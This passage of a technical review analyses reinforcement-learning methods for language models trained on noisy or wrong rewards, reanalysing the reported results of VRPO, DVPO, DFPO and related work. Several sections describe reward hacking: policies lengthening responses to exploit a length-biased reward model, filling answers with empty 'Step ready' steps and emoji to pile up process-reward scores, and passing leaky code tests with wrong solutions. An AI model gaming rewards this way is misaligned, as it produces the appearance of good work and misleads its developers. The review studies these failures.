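| Before training | – | 22.37 | 25.0 | 34.64 | 33.5 |
| GRPO | no | 14.41 | 15.7 | 35.19 | 35.2 |
| Reinforce++ | no | 18.59 | 20.6 | 36.60 | 35.2 |
| Dr.GRPO | no | 23.65 | 25.4 | 36.59 | 35.2 |
| λ-GRPO | no | 24.08 | 26.4 | 37.47 | 35.4 |
| PPO | yes | 20.60 | 21.8 | 34.55 | 34.2 |
| VRPO | yes | 25.08 | 25.4 | 38.14 | 36.7 |

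VRPO has the highest average across the seven benchmarks with both models, and PPO ends slightly below the starting point with both. For the weaker model, though, 2.4 of the 2.7 points VRPO gained over the starting point come from AIME24, which has only 30 problems. The score on AIME24 rose from 6.67% to 23.33%, equivalent to solving seven problems instead of two.

If a model attempts each problem once, a score of 23% on 30 problems has a standard error of almost 8 points, which alone can shift the seven-test average by about 1.1 points. Some of the AIME24 scores aren't whole numbers of problems (41.67% of 30 is 12.5), so Zhu and colleagues probably averaged several attempts. Averaging reduces the error, but not the part that comes from having only 30 problems.

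Without AIME24, VRPO on the weaker model is level with Dr.GRPO and a point behind λ-GRPO. Neither of those methods has a value model, which counts against the claim that a strong value model is essential under noisy rewards. A strong value model may be one way to avoid the damage that PPO and GRPO suffered, and improved versions of GRPO may be another. VRPO mostly prevented harm on MATH-500, the largest of the four mathematics tests, where it gained 0.6 points (three problems out of 500) while GRPO lost 21 and PPO lost 4.

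The results for Qwen3-8B are better evidence. VRPO improved on the starting model in all seven tests and still led λ-GRPO by 1.3 points when AIME24 is excluded, although 1.1 of those points come from AMC23, another small test (40 problems). Some of these numbers are inconsistent in the paper. The text gives VRPO's mathematics average for this model as 60.55%, but the scores in the tables average 63.88%. λ-GRPO's AIME24 score is 50.00% in one table and 53.33% in another.

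The three knowledge tests contribute very little, because every method scores below 5% on all of them. GPQA normally offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Scores of 1–4% suggest that the models had to answer without the options or that many answers failed a format check.

Zhu and colleagues repeated VRPO's Qwen3-8B mathematics run with four random seeds and got averages from 63.46% to 63.94%. They conclude that the improvements are statistically significant, but they report repeated seeds only for VRPO, and a comparison also requires knowing how much the baselines vary. PPO scored 58.40% in its one reported run. Shan and colleagues found that ordinary critics are sensitive to seeds, but PPO's score would still have to vary a great deal to close a 5-point gap. VRPO's lead over λ-GRPO is much less certain, because λ-GRPO averages 63.74% with the second of its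 two AIME24 scores, which is within VRPO's range.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter one. VRPO averaged 34.56% over the seven tests, compared with 32.51% for PPO and 30.78% for the starting model. AIME24 accounts for 1.7 points of VRPO's 2.05-point lead over PPO.

### Llama, where most labels were wrong

Qwen models may have seen some mathematics benchmarks during pretraining, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. Only 42.33% of its training labels were correct. Every method lowered the model's average score on the four mathematics tests, from 25.31% to 24.85% with VRPO, 23.88% with GRPO and 22.79% with PPO.

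In the experiment with the most wrong labels for a value model to correct, VRPO's average score fell least, but its MATH-500 score fell about as much as those of PPO and GRPO, which lack its additions. Llama scored 49.80% on MATH-500 before training, 41.40% after VRPO, 41.00% after PPO and 42.40% after GRPO. VRPO's advantage in the average comes mainly from AIME24 and, over PPO, from AMC23. Only MATH-500 has enough problems to measure a difference of a few points reliably.

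In a second experiment, Llama trained on the test questions themselves, again with majority-vote references. VRPO scored 26.14%, 0.8 points above the starting model, while PPO and GRPO scored below it. The whole improvement came from AMC23, where VRPO's score rose by the equivalent of 1.3 problems.

### Removing and moving the parts

Most of the ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, also train on the test questions. The model answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer. The model never sees the official answers, so any gain comes from reinforcing answers it already tends to give. The table shows averages over the four mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-7B, several of them recalculated from the individual scores.

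| Variant | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.38 |
| PPO | 39.52 |
| GRPO | 40.31 |
| Bottleneck only | 38.52 |
| Entropy and perplexity losses only | 39.30 |
| VRPO (both) | 42.41 |
| VRPO with two bottleneck layers | 42.80 |

Each addition alone scores below PPO, which is the relevant comparison, and only the combination scores above it, by 2.9 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each addition makes training more robust by itself, but they base this on each one beating the untrained model.

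The two parts may depend on each other, because a bottleneck discards information and the language losses might ensure that what remains is useful. Some of the jump could also be chance. AMC23 accounts for 1.7 of the 2.9 points. The score there is about 51% with either part alone, 55% with PPO and 61.67% with both parts. The difference between one part and both is about four problems out of 40.

The 80% threshold raises a similar concern, because Zhu and colleagues chose it from nine settings using the same benchmarks on which they report VRPO's score. Choosing this way tends to overstate the score. Accuracy rose from 38.5% with the language losses applied to no tokens to 42.4% at 80% of tokens, was 42.3% at 85%, and fell to 41.2% at 100%. But it changed fairly smoothly across the settings, and 80% also did best when a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, computed the entropy and perplexity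 scores. With that model, accuracy was 38.40% at 50% of tokens, 41.36% at 80% and 39.94% at 100%.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the two losses with ordinary cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction. The value model then gave 39.51%, or 39.61% when the loss applied only to the uncertain tokens, which is no better than PPO. This is puzzling because the perplexity loss is itself a cross-entropy on uncertain tokens. If both losses apply to the same tokens, the entropy term must account for the remaining 2.8 points, and that term only makes the network more confident. Zhu and colleagues instead think cross-entropy trains the value model to solve the task, whereas their losses train it to recognise meaningful text.

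Another experiment applied the losses to the policy instead of the value model. Accuracy was 37.90% with the entropy and perplexity losses and 38.29–38.42% with cross-entropy, about 4 points below VRPO. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the value model is the better place to handle uncertainty about the reward. The result makes it unlikely that extra language training helps any network equally. But minimising a policy's entropy also narrows the distribution it samples tokens from, so it explores less and has fewer chances to find right answers. This could lower its score whether or not the rewards are wrong.

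### A phone assistant trained on a learned reward

Zhu and colleagues tested VRPO on conversations, supplied by Honor, in which an assistant answers phone calls for a user, for example from a bank, a courier or a landlord. The assistant has to work out what the call is about, follow the user's instructions for that kind of call and end the conversation properly. They trained a reward model on 36,000 labelled examples and then trained the policy on 80,000 further conversations. Both networks started from Qwen3-8B.

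For the evaluation, GPT-4o played the caller and scored the dialogues against fixed criteria. The average below combines scores for task completion, handling of details in the caller's questions, and the fluency and coherence of the replies. One more run used ordinary PPO with the improvements applied to the reward model.

| Step | GRPO | PPO | PPO with improved reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
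| 0 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 83.63 | 88.17 | 85.47 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 81.40 | 81.00 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 39.10 | 52.40 | 55.53 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 36.27 | 48.07 | 49.77 | 83.77 |
| Last | 36.17 | 40.13 | 47.67 | 83.80 |

Zhu and colleagues labeled the same scores as steps 250 to 1,000 in an earlier version of the paper, which leaves the spacing of the measurements uncertain but not their order.

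PPO and VRPO both improve on the starting model at first, and their best scores are nearly the same. PPO then collapses, while VRPO declines slowly and ends 2 points below the starting model. On task completion alone, VRPO rises from 72.1% to 75.9% at step 100 and ends at 68.9%.

Length explains much of the collapse. Zhu and colleagues report that responses grew sharply under PPO and GRPO because longer responses earned higher rewards. Under VRPO, the average length stayed between 94 and 95. GRPO has no value model, so the growth of its responses suggests that the reward model scores longer responses higher. PPO's value model may have added to the problem. In the one example Zhu and colleagues plot, PPO's advantages rise toward the end of a correct response, which could encourage longer ones.

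Zhu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against those of four annotators on 1,110 dialogues. On a five-point scale, the annotators averaged 4.526 and GPT-4o averaged 4.505. Similar averages don't prove that they agreed on individual dialogues. The annotators also work for the company, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge when they call for independent ones. But a small scoring error couldn't explain a fall from 88% to 40%.

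### Correction or a slower collapse

The dialogue result has two possible explanations. The first is correction, in which the value model has learned that padding adds nothing, so it predicts a lower return than the reward model will give, and bootstrapping from that prediction keeps the policy from learning to pad. The second is that the policy still moves toward the biased reward, but slowly enough that the run ends before the collapse.

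VRPO's flat response length is the best evidence that it corrects reward errors, because a policy that was merely learning slowly should still drift toward longer responses. VRPO's score also held steady between step 200 and the last measurement, while PPO's fell by another 8 points.

VRPO's scores fit a slower version of PPO's collapse well. A PPO run at half speed would score 88.17% at step 100 and 81.40% at step 200, and VRPO scored 88.07% and 83.77%. VRPO's flat response length would also fit if PPO's responses were still short at step 100. A longer run could settle this, because if VRPO only slows the collapse, a longer run would eventually show it.

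VRPO's best score is also no higher than PPO's. If the value model had removed the bias from the reward, the policy should have kept improving after the point where PPO's policy started to exploit that bias. Instead, it later lost everything it had gained. Stopping PPO at step 50 would have produced an assistant as good as VRPO's best. VRPO's benefit is that stopping late does far less harm, which matters a lot to developers who have no trustworthy way to judge when to stop.

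It is also unclear where a correction would have come from, since the value model trained on the reward model's scores, which favoured length. The run with the improved reward model ended only 7.5 points above plain PPO, so changing the value model worked better than improving the reward model in this experiment. But VRPO's value model may not have learned what the raters wanted, because slower updates would produce the same ranking.

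The majority-vote experiments are ambiguous in the same way. None of the paper's tables separates the problems with correct labels from those with wrong ones, so a better average could come from learning more from the correct labels, avoiding instability, or resisting the wrong labels. There is also no run with clean labels. If VRPO beat PPO by just as much in such a run, its additions would be a general improvement to the value model, with no special connection to reward errors. Shan and colleagues similarly object that experiments on VRPO and similar methods don't isolate how much of the performance comes from a more accurate value function.

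### Measurements of the value model

Zhu and colleagues also tried to show directly that VRPO's value model is accurate. During training, its explained variance rose steadily, its prediction error fell, and large outliers became rarer. But they measured these changes against returns built from the noisy rewards, so the improvements aren't evidence that the value model corrects reward errors. GAE also mixes the value model's own later predictions into these returns, which makes agreement easier when λ is low. Zhu and colleagues caution that the figures are only relative indicators of training quality.

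Zhu and colleagues also measured whether important words get high advantages. They had GPT-4o identify the keywords in 320 responses from the seven benchmarks, then counted how many were among the 20 tokens with the highest advantages. The overlap was 24.02% for PPO and 26.78% for VRPO. VRPO's overlap was higher on all four mathematics tests, by 3 to 7.5 points, and slightly higher on GPQA, but PPO's was higher on SimpleQA (30.80% to 26.20%) and Humanity's Last Exam (22.00% to 20.20%).

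Overlap with keywords is weak evidence of correctness. If the policy wrongly answers "14" to the percentage question, "14" is still a keyword, and a label that marks it correct would give it a high advantage. A value model that helped the policy learn its mistakes more efficiently could therefore score well on this measure.

The paper's worked example comes closer to showing that the value model can correct a reward error. In a physics problem about a nucleus that splits in two, VRPO gave higher advantages to a correct answer than to a wrong one and emphasised phrases such as "initial mass M". PPO gave low or inconsistent advantages to the correct answer and some high advantages to the wrong one. But this is a single problem, and Zhu and colleagues don't identify it as a disagreement case. If the reward was right for both answers, the example shows only that the value model used a correct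 reward well.

### What Zhu and colleagues concede

Zhu and colleagues claim less for VRPO in their limitations section than in the abstract. They write that it doesn't solve all forms of reward noise and describe it as a way to make the value model more robust. Because they lacked computing power, they ran the rule-based experiments only in mathematics and science and trained each model on a single dataset. They did most of the ablations on models trained on the test questions, though they say further ablations with separate training data showed no significant differences.

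The VRPO paper doesn't discuss whether a value model could learn a systematic bias from the reward and pass it on, and none of its experiments adds a known bias to the reward. Later methods such as *DVPO* (2025) and *DFPO* (2026) also try to make the value model robust to noisy rewards, but have it predict a distribution of returns instead of a single number.

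## Value models that predict a distribution of returns

The value models in DVPO and DFPO predict several quantiles of the return instead of its average. The 10% quantile, for example, is the number that the return falls below one time in ten.

Suppose a reward model scores phone conversations from 0 to 1. Partway through each of two conversations, the final score is equally likely to be any of five numbers.

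| State | Possible scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

An ordinary value model predicts 0.6 for both states. The quantiles show that B usually leads to a better score than A but occasionally to a 0. If the reward model gives that 0 by mistake to a conversation that deserves 0.8, B's true average is 0.76. If the 0 is correct because the assistant sometimes hangs up on the caller, the average of 0.6 is correct too. The quantiles are the same in both cases, so they can show where an error might be but not whether there is one.

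When the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, the mean return determines the whole distribution, so the spread adds no information. For example, a mean of 0.7 implies that 70% of returns are 1 and 30% are 0. Both papers' mathematics and science experiments use rule-based rewards, which are normally of this kind. Learning quantiles could still help in these experiments, but only by changing how the network trains.

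### How DVPO trains and uses the quantiles

DVPO's value model has three output heads on a shared network. Each head predicts 200 quantiles, and the method averages the heads. For the quantile at level $\tau$, let $u$ be the target minus the prediction. The basic loss is

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big|\; L_\delta(u)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u<0]$ is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. The Huber loss $L_\delta$ is a squared error for small errors but grows only in a straight line for large ones. At $\tau = 0.1$, a prediction that is too high costs nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles near the bottom of the range. The straight-line part limits the influence of outliers. A freak score of −50 pulls on the prediction no harder than any other large error, whereas under squared error its pull would grow with its distance.

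Further terms adjust the distribution's shape, especially in its tails. The lower tail is the lowest 10% of the quantiles, and the upper tail is a similar group at the top. One term gives errors on low quantiles extra weight, and two others match the average of each tail to the target's. Another penalises a predicted mean that is below the target mean, but not one that is above it. The asymmetry is clearest in the term for the spread of the tails:

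$$\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\theta) - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\theta')\big]_+ + \big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{high}}(\theta') - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{high}}(\theta)\big]_+$$

Here $\theta$ are the predicted quantiles, $\theta'$ are the target quantiles, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first part penalises a lower tail that is wider than the target's, and the second penalises an upper tail that is narrower than the target's. According to *DVPO*, narrowing the lower tail dampens noisy low returns, and widening the upper tail preserves exploration.

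DVPO computes an advantage by applying the GAE formula to each of 200 quantiles and averaging the results. At every λ, this gives the same advantage as applying GAE to the mean of the quantiles, because GAE only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants. For example, suppose three quantiles are 0, 0.5 and 1 before a token, and 0.4, 0.7 and 1 after it. With λ = 0 and no reward yet, the differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.2. The means are 0.5 and 0.7, which also differ by 0.2.

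The policy receives an ordinary advantage computed from the mean prediction, so the spread matters only if training on it changes that mean. The variance term doesn't change the mean directly. It moves the quantiles in a tail toward their own average, which leaves that average unchanged, so it can affect the mean only through the shared weights or the other losses. The one-sided penalty on the mean more directly pushes value predictions up, whether or not the observed rewards are too low.

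### Taking the minimum instead

The main baseline in the DVPO paper is robust Bellman PPO, a pessimistic version of PPO. Several heads each predict a value, and the lowest prediction serves as both the value estimate and the training target. Suppose one token leads to a state that three heads all value at 0.6, and another leads to a state that they value at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both average 0.6, but the minimum is 0.6 for the first state and 0.3 for the second, so bootstrapping steers the policy toward the first.

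Taking the minimum across heads protects against a head that has fitted a few accidentally high rewards. It helps little against a reward model that consistently overrates long responses, because every head trains on the same scores and can learn the same bias. *DVPO* also objects that the minimum discards information about good outcomes and makes the predictions collapse toward their lower bound.

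It isn't clear exactly what this baseline computed. *DFPO* describes it as the minimum over 200 predicted points of the distribution rather than over a few heads, yet both papers report identical scores for it on all seven benchmarks. If the 200 points were accurate quantiles of a 0-or-1 reward, their minimum would be 0 wherever the policy fails more than about 0.5% of the time. Such a value model would be almost useless, and its poor results would be weak evidence about milder forms of pessimism.

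### DFPO's flow

DFPO replaces the fixed list of quantiles with a flow, which is a rule for moving random numbers until they are distributed like the returns. The flow runs separately at each token, over an artificial time $t$ from 0 to 1. A network computes each number's velocity $v$ from its current position, $t$ and the text so far. The flow turns 50 random numbers into 50 possible returns, which are sorted to serve as quantiles. As in DVPO, the advantage used to train the policy is an average over these quantiles.

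In training, DFPO picks a random starting number $x_0$ and a target return $x_1$, and draws a straight line between them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ at every point on the line. For a start of −0.5 and a return of 1, that velocity is 1.5.

Two extra losses keep the paths consistent. The first repeats this training with the model's own current average in place of the target return, so a single surprising reward changes the flow less. The second takes two points on the same line, at times $t$ and $1-t$, and compares the endpoints they predict. For example, a number at 0.1 with velocity 1 at time 0.2 should end at 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. If the line also passes through 0.7 with velocity 1.5 at time 0.8, the predicted endpoint there is 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.0. The penalty is the squared difference, 0.01. *DFPO* proves that if the endpoints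 agree at all times, the paths are straight, so a single step can replace many small ones.

A single step also gave the best results, with an average accuracy of 40.25%, against 38.26% for five steps and 39.53% for twenty. But using one step may remove the distribution that the flow was meant to provide. At time 0, the position is the starting number, which training pairs with a return at random. The velocity with the smallest squared error is therefore the average return minus the starting number, and one step with that velocity takes every starting number to the average return. The consistency losses also encourage this collapse. DFPO's tail losses, which are like DVPO's, counteract it, so some spread may remain, but the best version of DFPO could be closer to an ordinary value model than one would expect from its design.

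DFPO also gives some states up to 1.5 times the training weight of others. The weight is larger where the predicted return depends more strongly on the starting number, which generally means the returns are more spread out. The paper introduces this weighting as a defence against noisy supervision, but random reward errors also spread out the returns, so the weighting can give noisy states more influence.

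### Results with majority-vote labels

DVPO, DFPO and VRPO share a first author and come from the same two institutions. All three train Qwen3-8B on the same majority-vote labels and test it on the same seven benchmarks. Their results are therefore not three independent confirmations that value models can handle wrong rewards.

The table shows average percentage accuracy on the four mathematics tests after training on each set of labels. FlowRL trains the policy to match a distribution of rewards.

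| Method | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.40 | 58.40 |
| GRPO | 59.26 | 60.29 |
| PPO | 58.40 | 63.27 |
| Robust Bellman PPO | 60.56 | 60.74 |
| FlowRL | 65.32 | 64.47 |
| DVPO | 66.45 | 66.48 |
| DFPO | 66.0 | 67.29 |

DVPO and DFPO outperform the other methods with both sets of labels. However, DVPO gained 8 points in mathematics whether it trained on mathematics or on science. Correcting wrong mathematics labels can't explain the gain from training on science. Steadier training would be a simpler explanation for both gains, although the value model might have corrected science labels in a way that also improved mathematics.

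DVPO beats PPO by 8 points after mathematics training, and 5 of those points come from AIME24, which also accounts for much of VRPO's lead. On MATH-500, DVPO scored 90.0%, PPO 86.4% and GRPO 89.2%.

The baselines' scores also differ between the two papers. After mathematics training, Reinforce++ averages 61.35% in *DVPO* and 63.81% in *DFPO*, and Dr.GRPO averages 61.64% and 64.17%. Neither paper explains the differences, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between methods is weak evidence. DFPO's average over all seven benchmarks after science training varied less, from 39.74% to 40.25% across four random seeds, and the main results use the best seed. DFPO's tables don't include DVPO, the method it most directly extends. Across the two papers, DVPO scores slightly higher after mathematics training and DFPO scores slightly higher after science training.

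Predicting quantiles was not enough to beat PPO. With science labels and only the basic quantile loss, accuracy averaged 36.63% over the seven benchmarks, against 37.34% for PPO. Adding a term for agreement between heads raised the average to 38.02%. Matching the tail averages then raised it to 38.42%, and a one-sided penalty on the mean raised it to 38.65%. The final terms, which control the spread and curvature of the tails, raised it to 39.63%. AIME24 accounts for 0.7 points of that last 1-point gain, so the evidence for the asymmetric tails is largely a difference of 1.5 problems on that benchmark.

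### Results on the phone assistant

Both papers also trained on VRPO's phone-call data, this time with 50,952 conversations, and kept calls about finance, healthcare, transport and social life out of training. The untrained assistant averaged 86.26% across these four domains and everyday services. *DVPO* compared the methods after a limited number of steps because some deteriorated badly in longer runs. DVPO scored 86.79%, PPO 85.20% and GRPO 28.75%. Robust Bellman PPO has no score because it often did not follow the required response format.

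DFPO's longer runs reveal more about what the value model did.

| Step | PPO | DFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| 250 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| 500 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| 750 | 68.4 | 86.5 |
| 1,000 | 61.5 | 87.3 |
| Last | 60.1 | 86.7 |

DFPO avoided PPO's collapse but hardly improved on the starting model. PPO gained 2.5 points by step 250, a score DFPO never reached. If DFPO had corrected the reward, its policy should have made that early gain and kept it, so its nearly flat scores look more like the result of smoothing than of correction.

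### Which errors fall in the lower tail

DVPO's tail terms are based on the assumption that low returns are more likely to be wrong than high ones. According to the paper's appendix, contracting the lower tail filters out "pessimistic noise", and taking the minimum over heads limits the effect of unusually high rewards. Whether either helps depends on whether the errors make rewards too low or too high.

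The reason is easier to see with a cruder method, in which a value model leaves out either the lowest or the highest fifth of the returns from a state and averages the rest.

| Situation | True value | Average observed reward | Ignoring the lowest fifth | Ignoring the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers right, checker rejects 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All answers wrong, checker accepts 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
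| 80% of answers right, checker perfect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 |

Ignoring low returns corrects the false negatives in the first row but makes the false positives in the second row worse. The first and third rows have the same observed rewards, so no rule for handling the tails can be right for both. DVPO doesn't delete returns, and its effect on the mean is less direct, but its asymmetry also favours high returns.

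False positives usually do more harm than false negatives. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common mathematical formatting mark. The policy stopped using the mark and ended up about as accurate as with a clean verifier. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were being accepted by about step 50, and its accuracy stalled. These runs had no value model, but they suggest that DVPO's asymmetry targets false negatives, which training can often recover from anyway.

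Some real verifiers err only by rewarding wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies test suites that let wrong code pass, and treats the error as persisting for a given task and always rewarding wrong code. It cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Contracting the lower tail of the predicted distribution can't remove these false rewards, and preserving the upper tail may help the policy find them.

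DVPO's training data probably also contain many rewards that are too high. Suppose the majority answer to a problem is wrong, and the policy gives that answer 70% of the time, the right answer 20% and other wrong answers 10%. The average observed reward is 0.7, but the true value is 0.2, so raising the low returns would move the estimate further from the truth. VRPO's experiments suggest that the reward model for the phone task overrates length, which also makes some rewards too high.

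Neither *DVPO* nor *DFPO* controls whether the errors are false positives or false negatives, or reports separate results for the two. Both use the errors that voting and the reward model happen to make. Both also vary the strength of the tail control and find that 0.1 works better than 0 or 0.2. But they don't test the reverse asymmetry, with a contracted upper tail and a widened lower one, so their gains can't be attributed to the assumption that low returns are the noisy ones.

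## Using the value model as the reward

A value model can fully override a wrong reward only if its output is part of the policy's training target. When used as a baseline, it doesn't change the expected direction of the update. With bootstrapping, the update for the last tokens still depends on the observed reward. For a stronger correction, developers can replace the reward with the value model's score, mix the two, or drop responses where they conflict.

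Suppose a policy answers the earlier percentage question with "24/2" 40% of the time, "12" 40% and "14" 20%. The checker accepts only "12", and the value model scores the three finished answers at 0.8, 1 and 0.1. The table shows the expected change in each answer's logit.

| Answer | True reward | Observed reward | Value model's score | Half-and-half mix | "24/2" dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
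| 24/2 | +0.08 | −0.16 | +0.02 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 12 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| 14 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Of the three methods, only replacement encourages "24/2" here. A mix would do so only if the value model's score had more than 87% of the weight. Dropping the response removes the penalty on a right answer but doesn't make the policy more likely to write it again. With all three methods, the value model's mistakes affect the policy, which may learn to exploit them.

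### Reward estimation in robots and games

Replacing the reward with a learned estimate predates language-model training. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, where a reward arrives at every step. They trained one network to predict the current step's reward and used its prediction in place of the observed reward. A separate value model predicted the return.

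If the estimator averages $N$ independent observations of the same step, the variance of its estimate is $1/N$ of the variance of a single reward. Romoff and colleagues used neural networks on the robot tasks and found that the variance of the value model's training targets fell by 60–77%, depending on the type of noise.

They compared the method with the better of two PPO baselines on four robot tasks. With Gaussian noise, the average improvement grew from 29% at the lowest noise level to 176% at the highest. Without noise, the estimator made performance 8% worse. When they randomly replaced rewards with 0, it made little difference on average until 90% of the rewards were missing.

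The noise in these experiments always left the expected reward equal to the true reward or a positive multiple of it, so the average update already favoured the right behaviour and the estimator helped by smoothing. The estimator is trained by regression on observed rewards, so it would learn a systematic bias just as a value model does. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) similarly objects that the method suits zero-mean noise and loses its effect under more general errors.

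*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) avoids part of this problem by predicting the most common reward instead of the average. Suppose one movement should get a reward of 9, but a faulty sensor reports 0 in 40% of cases, so the movement's average observed reward is 5.4. Another movement should get 6 and always does. An estimator that predicts averages ranks the second movement higher, but one that predicts the most common rewards, 9 and 6, ranks them correctly.

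Their network divides the range of rewards into intervals and predicts a probability for each, and the method then shifts the observed reward into the most probable interval. They tested it on four robot tasks with up to 70% of the rewards moved to a wrong interval. Even when the method had to infer the intervals from the data, it was best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings. Romoff and colleagues' estimator reached that level in about a dozen settings, and on average it did no better than ordinary PPO.

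This counts as correction as defined here, because the method can recover the right ranking when the average observed reward gives the wrong one. It works only if the true reward is the most common observed reward among the cases that the network treats as similar. This condition fails, for example, when a checker rejects every fraction, because the most common reward for a correct fraction is then 0.

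### Mixing learned scores with the reward

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added learned scores to a correctness reward for mathematics problems. One scoring model was trained much like a value model, to predict from a solution whether its answer was correct. Adding its score for the finished solution did not improve on the correctness reward alone. They suggest the score added nothing because training already had access to the correct outcome. The result therefore leaves open whether adding the score would help when the reward is wrong.

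Adding a process reward model's score at every step did serious harm. The policy learned to write long strings of empty steps such as "Step ready", and eventually single words and emoji. Each empty step scored only 0.1 or 0.2, but these positive scores added up, and one such response reached a total of 146.

Gao and colleagues stopped this by subtracting a threshold from each score and setting any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.12 earns −0.78, so extra steps can no longer raise the total. A second method uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, which also keeps the total bounded. Both methods stabilised training with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

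### Dropping responses where the scores conflict

Filtering uses the learned score only to decide which responses to train on. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied filtering to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, the policy gives the correct minimum number of weighings for finding a counterfeit coin, but its first weighing compares sides that would be unequal even if every coin were genuine.

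Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, has the policy generate more responses than the update needs. It ranks the responses that the checker accepted by their average score from a process reward model and keeps the top ones. Among the rejected responses, it keeps either those with the lowest scores or a random selection. The kept responses receive the checker's reward unchanged. Ye and colleagues prefer this to adding the process scores to the checker's reward because a process reward model trained in advance often scores the unfamiliar responses of a changing policy inaccurately, and direct optimisation exploits those errors.

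In a sample of 2,000 responses, 26.28% of those with a correct answer had flawed reasoning, according to Anthropic's Claude. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding a random half would have removed about 50%. The filter lowered the share of flawed responses from 26% to about 18%, but it also discarded nearly two sound responses for every flawed one. Even so, training with PROF improved accuracy by almost 2% more than the baselines did with the same compute.

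*DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with few reliable labels, can give a doubtful question a weight between 0 and 1, or replace its pseudo-label, instead of dropping the question.

Filtering can catch the checker's errors only if the learned score disagrees with the checker on them. Ye and colleagues' process reward model was trained separately and scored the reasoning as well as the outcome. A value model that has fully learned the checker's systematic errors will score "24/2" the same way the checker does, and the filter will keep the response with its wrong reward.

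### How RFPO turns a critic into a reward

Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) replaces the verifier entirely with a value model. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 45,000 written solutions. They trained it further with PPO on competition mathematics for 800 steps, using a rule-based verifier. By the end, the value model had been trained on about 563,000 responses scored by the verifier. They then froze the value model and continued training the policy from step 700, with the value model as the only source of reward.

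Both γ and λ were 1, so the critic's training target at every token was the verifier's final verdict. RFPO takes the prediction at the last token of each response as the score $v$, whether the response is finished or has reached the length limit. It then turns the score into a reward:

$$\hat r = \mathbf{1}\big[\,v - b(\ell) > \tau\,\big]$$

Here $b(\ell)$ is an offset that depends on response length $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Li and colleagues set both using 512 responses that the verifier had scored, and kept them fixed during the main runs.

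To find the offsets, they sorted the responses into ten groups by length. For each group, they subtracted the average score of all correct responses from the average score of the group's correct responses, did the same for incorrect responses, and averaged the two differences. Suppose the correct responses in one group score 0.2 below the average for correct responses, and the incorrect ones score 0.1 below theirs. The offset is −0.15, so subtracting it adds 0.15 to every score in the group. Treating correct and incorrect responses separately preserves the useful part of the relationship between length and score, which exists because long responses are more often wrong.

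With a threshold of 0.5215, 53.5% of responses earn a reward, the same share that the verifier accepted. In the example group, a response's score of 0.45 rises to 0.60, so it earns a reward of 1. The resulting rewards agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the same 512 responses.

The frozen critic also supplies the baseline, but at λ = 1 it influences the policy's direction almost entirely through the reward.

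Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that value models make long reasoning runs unstable. In their records, 23 of 29 runs that made several updates on each batch became unstable, compared with 8 of 45 that made only one. The comparison is only suggestive because the runs also differed in their rewards, starting models and batch sizes, but Li and colleagues used a single update per batch from then on.

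### What the frozen critic can predict

Across all responses, the frozen critic scored a correct one above an incorrect one 96% of the time. Much of this accuracy comes from recognising which problems are hard. Within-problem AUC removes that advantage by comparing only attempts at the same problem, and the critic's was 0.84. Ranking shorter attempts higher would give 0.58, and guessing would give 0.5.

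The 0.84 figure includes responses cut off by the length limit, which are rarely correct and therefore easy to rank below finished ones. Among finished responses only, within-problem AUC was 0.75, which means the critic ranks a wrong answer above a right answer to the same problem about a quarter of the time.

The critic's ranking improves as the response gets longer. Li and colleagues cut 1,024 responses at various points and compared the critic's scores with the final outcomes. The within-problem figures come from the 46 problems that had both correct and incorrect attempts.

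| Tokens visible | AUC over all responses | Within-problem AUC | Responses already finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.4% |
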